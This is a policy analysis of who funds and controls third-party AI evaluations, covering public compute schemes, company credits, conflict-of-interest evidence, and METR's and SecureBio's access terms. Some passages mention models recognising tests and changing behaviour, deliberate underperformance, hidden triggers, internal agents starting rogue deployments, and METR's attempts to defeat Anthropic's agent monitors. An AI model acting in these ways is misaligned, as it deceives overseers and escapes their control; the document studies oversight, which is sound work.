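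A bill before Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would write NAIRR into law, making it harder for a future administration to abolish. Booker and three other senators from both parties reintroduced it in spring 2026, and Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the CAISI bill, leads the House version with Don Beyer. The bill would also add testbeds, developed with NIST, and "structured access to AI models", which might help academics test models they can't download. FedScoop doesn't report any requirement that developers provide that access.

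### Britain's AI Research Resource and other public schemes

Britain's counterpart is the AI Research Resource, a group of shared national supercomputers that the government plans to expand twentyfold. The money comes from the £2 billion that the 2025 Spending Review gave to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World. That sum also covers £240 million for AISI and up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which would leave about £1.26 billion for the supercomputers and other projects to share.

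A multi-year settlement gives British researchers more certainty than annual appropriations give American ones. But the stated purpose of the expansion is the "discovery and advancement of AI technologies", and evaluators could get very little of a twentyfold increase if officials gave most of the computing time to people building models. Reserving 5% of the enlarged capacity for safety and evaluation would give that work as much computing power as the whole resource had before.

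A smaller American scheme, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is more directly useful for evaluation. This NSF project at Northeastern University will let researchers examine the calculations inside large language models. It uses NAIRR resources and a public supercomputer called DeltaAI. A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, and researchers who can see its internal calculations have a better chance of discovering this than those who see only its answers.

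NSF is also helping to create models for researchers to study. It has put $75 million and NVIDIA has put $77 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. If the institute publishes the training data as well as the weights, an evaluator can check whether a test's questions were in the data, which few developers allow outsiders to do.

Public computing can be fairly cheap once a government owns the machines. NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center just under $4 million to run its Bridges-2 supercomputer for two more years, including power, space and network maintenance. The machine has served more than 1,500 projects without charging the researchers. One year of operation costs about as much as three of the tests in the worked budget, although the $4 million doesn't include the original purchase.

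### Open-weight and closed models

Public processors are most valuable for testing open-weight models. A researcher can download the weights and run the model as often as the allocation permits. She can also remove its safeguards, train it further for harmful purposes, or examine its internal calculations. She doesn't need the developer's permission for each test, and the developer usually doesn't know about it. Another team can later repeat the work on the same version.

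The weights of a closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, stay on servers that the developer controls. Researchers can't run the model on a public supercomputer, so they send requests through an API and pay for the tokens. Public machines can still host the simulated environment in which the model works. In the worked budget, this would save $18,000 on rented machines but leave the $132,000 token bill. For MLE-Bench, using public processors could save about half the cost of a run.

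Academics who want to test closed models must pay list prices, which many can't afford, or ask for credits. Even with credits, they can normally test only what the developer sells to the public. Neither NAIRR nor a larger British supercomputer gives them access to an unreleased model or to a closed model without its safeguards.

This affects what academics can contribute. They can test how easily someone could remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, which no developer can prevent after release. But they are much less able to check the claims in OpenAI's system card for Astra.

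### Credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies

OpenAI promised NAIRR up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. At GPT-5.5's list prices, the full $1 million would cover the tokens for seven of the tests in the worked budget, or less than one test at the higher token cap. OpenAI also offered up to $250,000 in model access and ChatGPT accounts for applied research and coursework at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.

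Anthropic's offer was smaller and had a different purpose. The company promised access to Claude for 10 climate change researchers, plus teaching materials on writing good prompts. This doesn't help anyone test Claude for dangerous capabilities, though it may be good for climate research.

Eligibility for these offers depends on the subject or the institution. NSF doesn't say in its list of donations whether the credits expire, or whether a company can refuse a particular researcher or review a paper before publication. These terms matter more than the dollar amounts to someone planning a critical study. OpenAI's contracts with some outside assessors require written approval before publication, and an academic would want to know whether the free tokens come with a similar clause.

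Dollar figures for this kind of support are hard to find, but MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, publishes some. Its *Financial Transparency* lists $35,000 in API credits from Anthropic in late 2024, a $100,000 award from Google in 2025, and a March 2026 gift of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI, which MATS values at $120,000.

| Company | Recipient | Support | Stated value |
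| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | NAIRR | Azure credits, along with access to leading models, including OpenAI's | $20 million |
| OpenAI | NAIRR | Credits for safety, evaluation and social research | Up to $1 million |
| OpenAI | Minority-serving institutions, through NAIRR | Model access and ChatGPT accounts | Up to $250,000 |
| OpenAI | MATS | ChatGPT Pro and Codex access | $120,000 |
| Google | MATS | Gemini Academic Program award | $100,000 |
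| Anthropic | MATS | API credits | $35,000 |
| Anthropic | NAIRR | Access to Claude for 10 climate researchers | Not given |

OpenAI's gift to MATS is worth slightly less than the cost of the tokens for one test in the worked budget. MATS doesn't explain how it estimated the gift's value. The gift gives researchers access to finished products, which probably help them write code and analyse results more than run thousands of controlled tests.

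MATS could manage without these gifts, since it received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, roughly 200 times the value of Google's award. But a university group with a small grant may be unable to test a closed model at all without a few thousand dollars of credits. METR and the public institutes also use free access, but they have other funding and more influence with developers.

### Company donations inside a public scheme

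NAIRR would be much smaller without donations. The contributions with a stated dollar value add up to about $57 million, of which NVIDIA and Microsoft promised $50 million. That is almost twice what Congress gave the pilot for fiscal 2026. The comparison exaggerates the companies' share, because they made their promises for the whole pilot and probably valued them at list prices, and because the government also supplies supercomputers that it pays for separately.

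A company that donates credits to a public programme may be able to influence which questions the programme helps to answer. It can limit the credits to subjects it likes, as Anthropic did with climate change, or decline to renew them after a paper embarrasses it. Donors may also influence which projects are chosen. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, offered its experts' time to help with "project selection", and the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network planned to co-sponsor calls for proposals. Neither trains frontier models, but a developer that offered the same help would be helping to choose the researchers who evaluate its models.

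The source of a donation affects a researcher's independence. NVIDIA sells chips to most of the industry, and a researcher who uses its processors to test a downloaded model has little reason to please OpenAI. Credits for OpenAI's own models create a more direct dependence. Microsoft's gift falls somewhere between, because the company sells computing to everyone but has invested heavily in OpenAI.

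NAIRR's defenders reply that a public agency stands between donor and researcher. Bruch says the partnership lets academics benefit from companies' technology while advancing "open, independent foundational research". NSF argues that public and private resources together achieve more than a company or an agency could alone. NAIRR also has 28 outside partners and could survive losing most of them. It resembles the arrangement in which developers pay but don't choose the evaluator, and it is better than having each professor ask OpenAI for help.

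The reply is convincing for computing time, where researchers can often switch providers. It is weaker for closed models, because only OpenAI and its partners can supply OpenAI's models. NSF could strengthen its position by publishing the donors' terms and refusing credits that give donors the right to reject projects or approve papers.

NSF could also buy tokens itself. If Congress gave NAIRR another $30 million and NSF spent a tenth of it on model use at list prices, researchers could run 22 tests with the token budget used above and choose which companies' models to test. NSF might get a discount for buying in bulk. Researchers would still depend on developers to keep their accounts open, but they would no longer need to describe a study to a company it might reflect badly on before they could afford to start.

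## Does payment by the tested company change what evaluators report?

Much of the argument over who should pay rests on a claim about behaviour, namely that an evaluator will go easier on a developer that pays it. A simple model shows when softening a finding would be worth the evaluator's while. It has four terms:

- *F* is the fees the evaluator expects to earn from the developer in future.
- *d* is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing those fees.
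- *c* is the chance that somebody discovers the softening.
- *K* is what the evaluator would then lose, mainly fees from other clients.

Softening pays when *d* × *F* is greater than *c* × *K*.

Suppose a developer pays a firm $700,000 per test and would normally order six more tests over the next two years, so *F* is $4.2 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points, the firm's expected loss is $840,000. Suppose also that softening the report has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost the firm $10 million. The expected penalty is then $500,000, so the firm gains by softening the report. It would lose by doing so if the chance of discovery were above 8.4%.

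Each row of this table changes one term and leaves the others alone. All the numbers are invented.

| Reform | Term it changes | Expected gain from softening | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | $840,000 | $500,000 |
| Pay for a test can't depend on its result | None | $840,000 | $500,000 |
| An outside body assigns evaluators | *d* falls to 2 points | $84,000 | $500,000 |
| The evaluator must hand over after three more tests | *F* falls to $2.1 million | $420,000 | $500,000 |
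| Other evaluators repeat some tests | *c* rises to 20% | $840,000 | $2 million |
| An overseer can withdraw accreditation | *K* rises to $20 million | $840,000 | $1 million |

The ban on pay that depends on results does not change *F* because *F* counts only future fees. An evaluator that takes no fees has an *F* of zero but could still lose access.

The model does not account for evaluators' honesty. Many evaluators would refuse to soften a finding at any price, and others might soften one without noticing. The model still helps in interpreting the evidence, most of which comes from other industries.

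### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment took place in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator.

This system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the readings.

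*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different audit system. The sample was all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules, which made four changes, and left the other 240 under the old ones.

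| Change | How it worked | Effect in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The researchers picked the auditor, and the factory had to accept it | Lowers *d* |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from money raised for the study | Lowers *d*; the higher fee also gives auditors more to lose, which raises *K* |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning the factory | Raises *c* |
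| Accuracy pay, in the second year only | The most accurate half of auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the last quarter $700 | Adds a reward for honesty |

To see how auditors behaved under the old rules, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories in the comparison group. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories there exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

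The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. They didn't end the problem, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of factories. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

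Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. This result is less certain than the one on reporting. A few factories in the comparison group had very high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

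These results cannot be attributed to the change in who paid, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Two patterns suggest that checking had an effect of its own, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, just when accuracy pay began. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

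There is no similar evidence for central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the experiment depended on one another. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings if nobody re-checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still have won business without random assignment. The Gujarat experiment therefore offers little support for a pooled fund that pays AI evaluators but never checks their work. It also didn't show what happens when the companies being examined supply the money, because the factories didn't finance the central pool.

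### Bond ratings and drug trials

Studies of bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

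While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, because Moody's would have raised its ratings too. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. This fits the model, since a larger *F* makes leniency more tempting.

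Still, S&P didn't switch at random, and something else about the agency may have changed in 1974. The higher ratings also weren't necessarily wrong, because S&P could have been too harsh before the switch if investors preferred a cautious agency. The comparison shows that ratings moved in the direction the new customers wanted, but not whether they became more or less accurate.

Medicine has far more data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A ratio above 1 in this table means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

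| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate-quality for effectiveness and low-quality for conclusions. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to support any claim.

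Sponsored studies were at least as rigorous as others by the usual measures, and they were more likely to use satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. Cochrane concludes that sponsorship introduces a bias that standard quality checks miss. For instance, a company can compare its drug with a weak alternative in an otherwise well-run trial. An AI developer could similarly commission a careful test of a risk on which it expects its model to do well.

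Companies probably prefer to test drugs that already look promising, which may explain some of the difference without any bias. The review also combines trials that companies ran themselves with trials they paid others to run, which in AI would mean combining in-house and contracted evaluation. Newer figures don't resolve either problem. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding, but this comparison has no group free of industry money.

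### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's payment to an outside evaluator concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI announced the problem set in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Even then, Epoch didn't explain what OpenAI had received in return.

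Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

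Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about any of this. The contract did allow Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically. Some of them might have refused to help if they had known that one developer would get the answers.

Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could use the problems to measure its progress while developing a model. Epoch staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders couldn't check this. When OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, the figure came from its own test, and Epoch hadn't yet verified it.

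Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. The holdout set was a more practical remedy because it lets Epoch test OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions no developer has.

None of this shows that Epoch softened a finding. OpenAI paid for ownership, access to the answers and temporary secrecy, and the contract granted all three before o3 had a score. The model above doesn't capture this kind of influence through contract terms. A rule requiring evaluators to publish those terms might have prevented it, but a rule against changing results for a client wouldn't have.

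In Epoch AI's defence, it had approached several possible funders before making the agreement with OpenAI. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot, but the full benchmark needed much more money. Without OpenAI's funding, it might have been smaller or never built.

### Private testing on LMArena

The other well-known AI case involves favouritism, but not necessarily payment. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models run by LMArena (now Arena), the public compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena uses a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn the votes into a score for each model. A high ranking gives a model's developer valuable publicity.

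*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million LMArena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that LMArena let some developers test many unreleased versions at once and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no academic laboratory doing the same, and concluded that only certain developers knew they could.

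Every score contains some luck, so choosing the best of several inflates the result even if the versions are identical. The researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other developers' models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart.

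Singh and colleagues are less clear about the size of the effect in their simulations. They say in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticise and has its own models on the list. They disclose this, and say that Cohere's experience with the list prompted the study.

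LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought this did not address the problem, because a model developer can still choose which version to release after seeing all the scores (Willison's blog). According to The Decoder, LMArena also disputed that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage, and said it tried to meet every developer's testing requests within its capacity.

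In a fuller response, Arena said the bias from choosing the best score disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised to state that all developers may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would also mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

The operator is right that fresh votes will average out luck, but they won't remove the advantage of choosing among versions. Some versions of a model please Arena's voters more than others, and a developer that tries 27 can find the one voters like best. Private testing also gives the developer more of the public's prompts. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained partly on Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, compared with 23.5% without that data.

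The study documents special treatment but not fees, so it can't show that payment caused the problem. An operator might favour large developers because their models attract visitors, and replacing developers' money with public funding wouldn't necessarily remove that incentive. The remedies Singh and colleagues propose, such as publishing every score and limiting private versions to perhaps three at a time, would work regardless of who paid.

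### Can someone re-check an AI evaluation?

In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by putting the same kind of instrument in the same pipe a few days later. An auditor who had reported half the pollution that the second team found would have to explain the difference. Many AI evaluations have no comparable true value to check against. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 depended on which passes its reviewers accepted, and UK AISI's estimate for hacking tasks depended on the token cap. An evaluator that wanted a low estimate could pick a low cap, give a defensible reason and report every number truthfully.

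This weakens re-checks as a deterrent. The chance of discovery, *c*, is the chance that somebody repeats the test multiplied by the chance that the repeat exposes the softening. In the worked case, repeating a fifth of the tests raised *c* to 20% because every repeat was assumed to be conclusive. If only a quarter of repeats were conclusive, *c* would be 5%, the same as with no reform, and evaluators would again gain from softening.

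AI evaluations are easier to repeat than pollution audits because a stored copy of a model stays the same, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. If the developer allows it, a second team can test exactly what the first one tested. It can also regrade the original transcripts. Anthropic found the fault in Irregular's test environments by going through old records. Evaluators could make repeats more conclusive by setting the token cap, the grading rules and the danger threshold before they see any results. They would still need judgement to decide whether a score means a model is safe to release.

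The effect in Gujarat is probably not the same size in AI evaluation either. Auditors there sold reports for less than the measurements cost, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent data. The AI evaluation market is also small enough that everyone in it knows everyone else's reputation. Duflo and colleagues think concentrated markets give auditors better reasons to be accurate, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed without oversight. Drug trials are a closer match because skilled people run them using respectable methods, and bias seems to enter through the choice of question and the wording of the conclusions.

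None of the studies described here directly compares paid and unpaid evaluators of AI models. The two alignment tests of Astra come closest, but OpenAI ran one of them itself, and the tests differed in design. Published reports help little because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

Directly comparing reports from paid and unpaid evaluators would be expensive. Suppose half of unpaid evaluators' reports were favourable and payment raised that share to 64%, as in the drug trials. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 200 reports from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At $690,000 a test, those 400 reports would cost more than $270 million.

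A cheaper experiment could give several hundred qualified people the same transcripts from one test and ask each to write a conclusion. The researcher would tell a random half that the developer was paying and might hire them again. This would miss any effect of payment on the choice of test, but it would isolate its effect on how people interpret the results, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't do.

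## How dependence on free access and tokens affects evaluators' independence

METR takes no fees from developers, but it depends on them for free tokens and pre-release access. With enough money, it could buy tokens for public models, but not pre-release access.

### The price of refusing free tokens

METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens for its "evaluations, research, and engineering". It doesn't say how many tokens it gets. The test in the worked budget used 60 billion tokens, which would cost $132,000 at GPT-5.5's list prices. Ten such tests a year would cost $1.32 million, about 9% of the $15 million that METR told donors it could use in 2026. METR could pay that from the $71 million its donors have since promised. With the higher token cap, ten tests would cost $13.2 million, most of the $15 million.

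METR could also pay list prices for the tokens it uses in engineering work and tests of public models, and accept free use only of unreleased models, which have no list price. Its pre-release work would depend on developers as much as before, but they would no longer subsidise the rest.

Evaluators who pay for access can still lose it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk being cut off or threatened with legal action, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour" to protect them.

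In the same paper, Adan and colleagues count credits as only partly under an evaluator's control because a company can withdraw them when it likes, whereas an evaluator controls a grant for as long as the funding lasts. In 12 African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources behind them were at most partly independent. This finding is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers judge independence by whether an evaluator can keep working without a supplier's approval.

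They also warn that a researcher who needs a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could endanger future access, even if no contract requires it and the company never asks for a change. METR has described how a similar concern affected its own work.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its May 2026 report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose, it wrote the public report.

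The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

A company could leave METR's project without the public finding out if it left before approving any non-public information for publication. Suppose five companies had joined, and one had left after METR found that the company's monitoring barely worked. The report on the other four could be accurate and still give readers too favourable a view of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

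The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It says nothing else the companies removed was important to those conclusions, though some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note in the text.

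METR says it accepted such terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It says this dependence affected the design of the project, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

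METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these compromises. Its main finding was unflattering to the companies: AI agents inside them could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. The effect of maintaining good relations is easier to see in what METR left out. The report doesn't compare the four companies, so readers can't tell which had the weakest monitoring, and that company faces little pressure from the report to improve. METR also doesn't say whether flattering claims had to meet the same standard as unflattering ones. If they didn't, the report could be slightly too favorable overall even though each claim in it is true.

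A reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in the spring, but the summer's incidents gave METR more bargaining power, because a company that has lost the public's trust has a good reason to want an evaluator that people believe. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic approached it about reviewing the Irregular incidents.

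METR says the project wasn't designed to provide "robust accountability". It tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026 and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### How METR's terms have changed

METR's agreements for its 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. In 2025, it tested OpenAI's o3 with little time and limited information about the model. Later that year, OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report on GPT-5 before publication.

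Access improved during this period. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that some evaluators had begun to see models' chains of thought and to get more time. For one evaluation in 2025, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's in-house results. Such an assurance is useful, but it doesn't let an evaluator check the in-house results itself.

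Companies controlled which non-public facts the Frontier Risk Report could include, but they no longer controlled the whole text. This is a substantial gain in independence, because a company that can block a report can bargain over its conclusions. But METR claims this improvement only for the industry-wide report. Developers usually negotiate each evaluation separately, so METR may not have had the same freedom in its 2026 tests of individual models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

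METR has also started examining more than finished models. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and an account of its attempts to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. An Anthropic employee initiated the monitoring work. Evaluators may therefore depend for some of their best opportunities on individuals inside a company, who could leave or lose influence.

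In return for access, METR limits what its staff can say. METR says they should comment on developers using only public information and avoid sweeping statements, such as that a particular company has nothing close to some capability, though they may say that one company's model scored higher than another's. It also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". These precautions help protect developers' secrets, but they also mean that the public might not find out if a developer refused METR access.

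### How the depth of access affects findings

Limited access can cause an evaluator to miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive). METR's inflated first estimate for GPT-5.4 was a kind of false positive.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. "Black-box" access lets an evaluator send prompts and read answers, "grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access makes those workings fully accessible. They discuss false positives only in general terms, arguing that more time and context prevent exaggeration. The table's last column applies that argument to each level.

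| Level | What the evaluator gets | False negatives | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box access, including the chain of thought, versions from during training, a version that doesn't refuse requests, and filters that can be switched off; basic information about training and in-house tests; at least 20 working days | Finds obvious dangers and can tell a refusal from an inability, but may miss hidden capabilities | Time to repeat surprising results |
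| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model selects words, and the probabilities of those words; details of tools and in-house test methods | Further training can bring out hidden capabilities | Less random error, and a better idea of what the released product could do |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to internal calculations; complete in-house reports and transcripts; more than 20 working days | Best chance of finding hidden triggers or deliberate underperformance | Full records against which to check a result |

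Evaluators can benefit from access to more than prompts and answers. Suppose a model gives a specific dangerous response once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator that collects 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance. If the developer allowed only 1,000 answers a day, collecting them would take a month. An evaluator that could see word probabilities could calculate the chance of that response directly, provided it already knew what response to look for.

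Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model undermines safety assessments when it recognises a test and adapts its behaviour. Deeper access also helps with this problem, but evaluators would still have to interpret the model's internal calculations correctly.

Charnock and colleagues relate their access levels to the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access and 20 working days is enough for most tests. They consider AL1 the minimum under the code and think developers could offer AL2 today. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information to describe current practice.

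Many outside tests don't reach even AL1. For instance, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the paper came out in January 2026, no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 working days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

### Why developers limit access

Security is the strongest reason for developers to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator, or a thief who broke into the evaluator's systems, could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that never refuses requests. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. White-box access carries the greatest risk because someone might use it to reconstruct part of the model.

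The AI industry hasn't agreed on how to manage these risks. It is still developing accepted standards for secure outside testing, whereas the nuclear industry already has recognised international safety guidelines, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025). The British defence think tank RUSI has set up a taskforce of developers, evaluators and security experts to work on the problem (*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

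Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and an evaluator that works with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, or letting them read sensitive documents only on site. The developer has to set up and supervise these arrangements, which is difficult if its security staff are already busy.

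Release schedules may matter even more to a developer. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to increase sales by 5%. A four-week delay would cost it about $77 million in revenue, which is far more than the cost of the tokens and more than 100 times the whole worked budget. The developer could avoid the delay by starting the test earlier, but if the model then changed before release, the evaluator would have tested a different version from the one the public gets.

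Security is a good reason to keep a model's weights on the developer's servers, and trade secrecy is a good reason to redact details of its design. Neither is a good reason to let a developer approve an evaluator's conclusions or leave an assessment without the public knowing.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which independent evaluators should work. METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Adan and colleagues interpret its minimum as open-ended use of the model, with enough computing power and time for exploratory tests.

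SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has explained how it applies each part.

| Part of the standard | What SecureBio does | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access and resources | Tests versions close to the one the public will get; asks for versions without safety filters or safety training; reports what it received and whether that was enough | The developer can refuse |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses whether it received funding for the test; rejects funding that depends on results; gives developers no control over its work | It accepts funding for some tests, and doesn't say whether free tokens count |
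| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports; shows developers a draft so that they can identify confidential business information | A developer can still narrow the test by limiting access |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the tests, tools, settings, results, model versions and length of access | Outsiders can't repeat tests that SecureBio keeps private |
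| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property; says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions; doesn't let developers hide poor results | People may disagree about what is confidential |

SecureBio's rule on redactions allows a developer to protect a trade secret but not to remove a finding because it is embarrassing. This seems stricter than the terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report, which let companies remove any non-public information about themselves. METR might reply that it withheld nothing essential and that four competing companies wouldn't have joined under SecureBio's rule.

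SecureBio also takes precautions beyond the standard. It keeps some test questions private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on other questions, which can reveal whether a developer has trained on the test. It gives developers summary scores without the answers to its private tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that existing ways of testing closed models neglect evaluators' privacy in particular. Unlike the European Commission, SecureBio cannot make a developer switch off logging to protect its tests.

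The forum's eight founding members are METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. SecureBio says it has adopted the standard for all its model assessments. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. None of the founding members develops frontier models, so the standard mainly binds evaluators, who have less power than developers. The best protection it offers is that evaluators who follow it must tell readers when a developer gave them too little access.

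Publicity works only if there is an evaluation to publish. Adan and colleagues observe that AEF-1 assumes that the evaluator has enough access to do the work. A developer that gives no evaluator access doesn't break any of AEF-1's rules.

### Anthropic's halt of cyber evaluations

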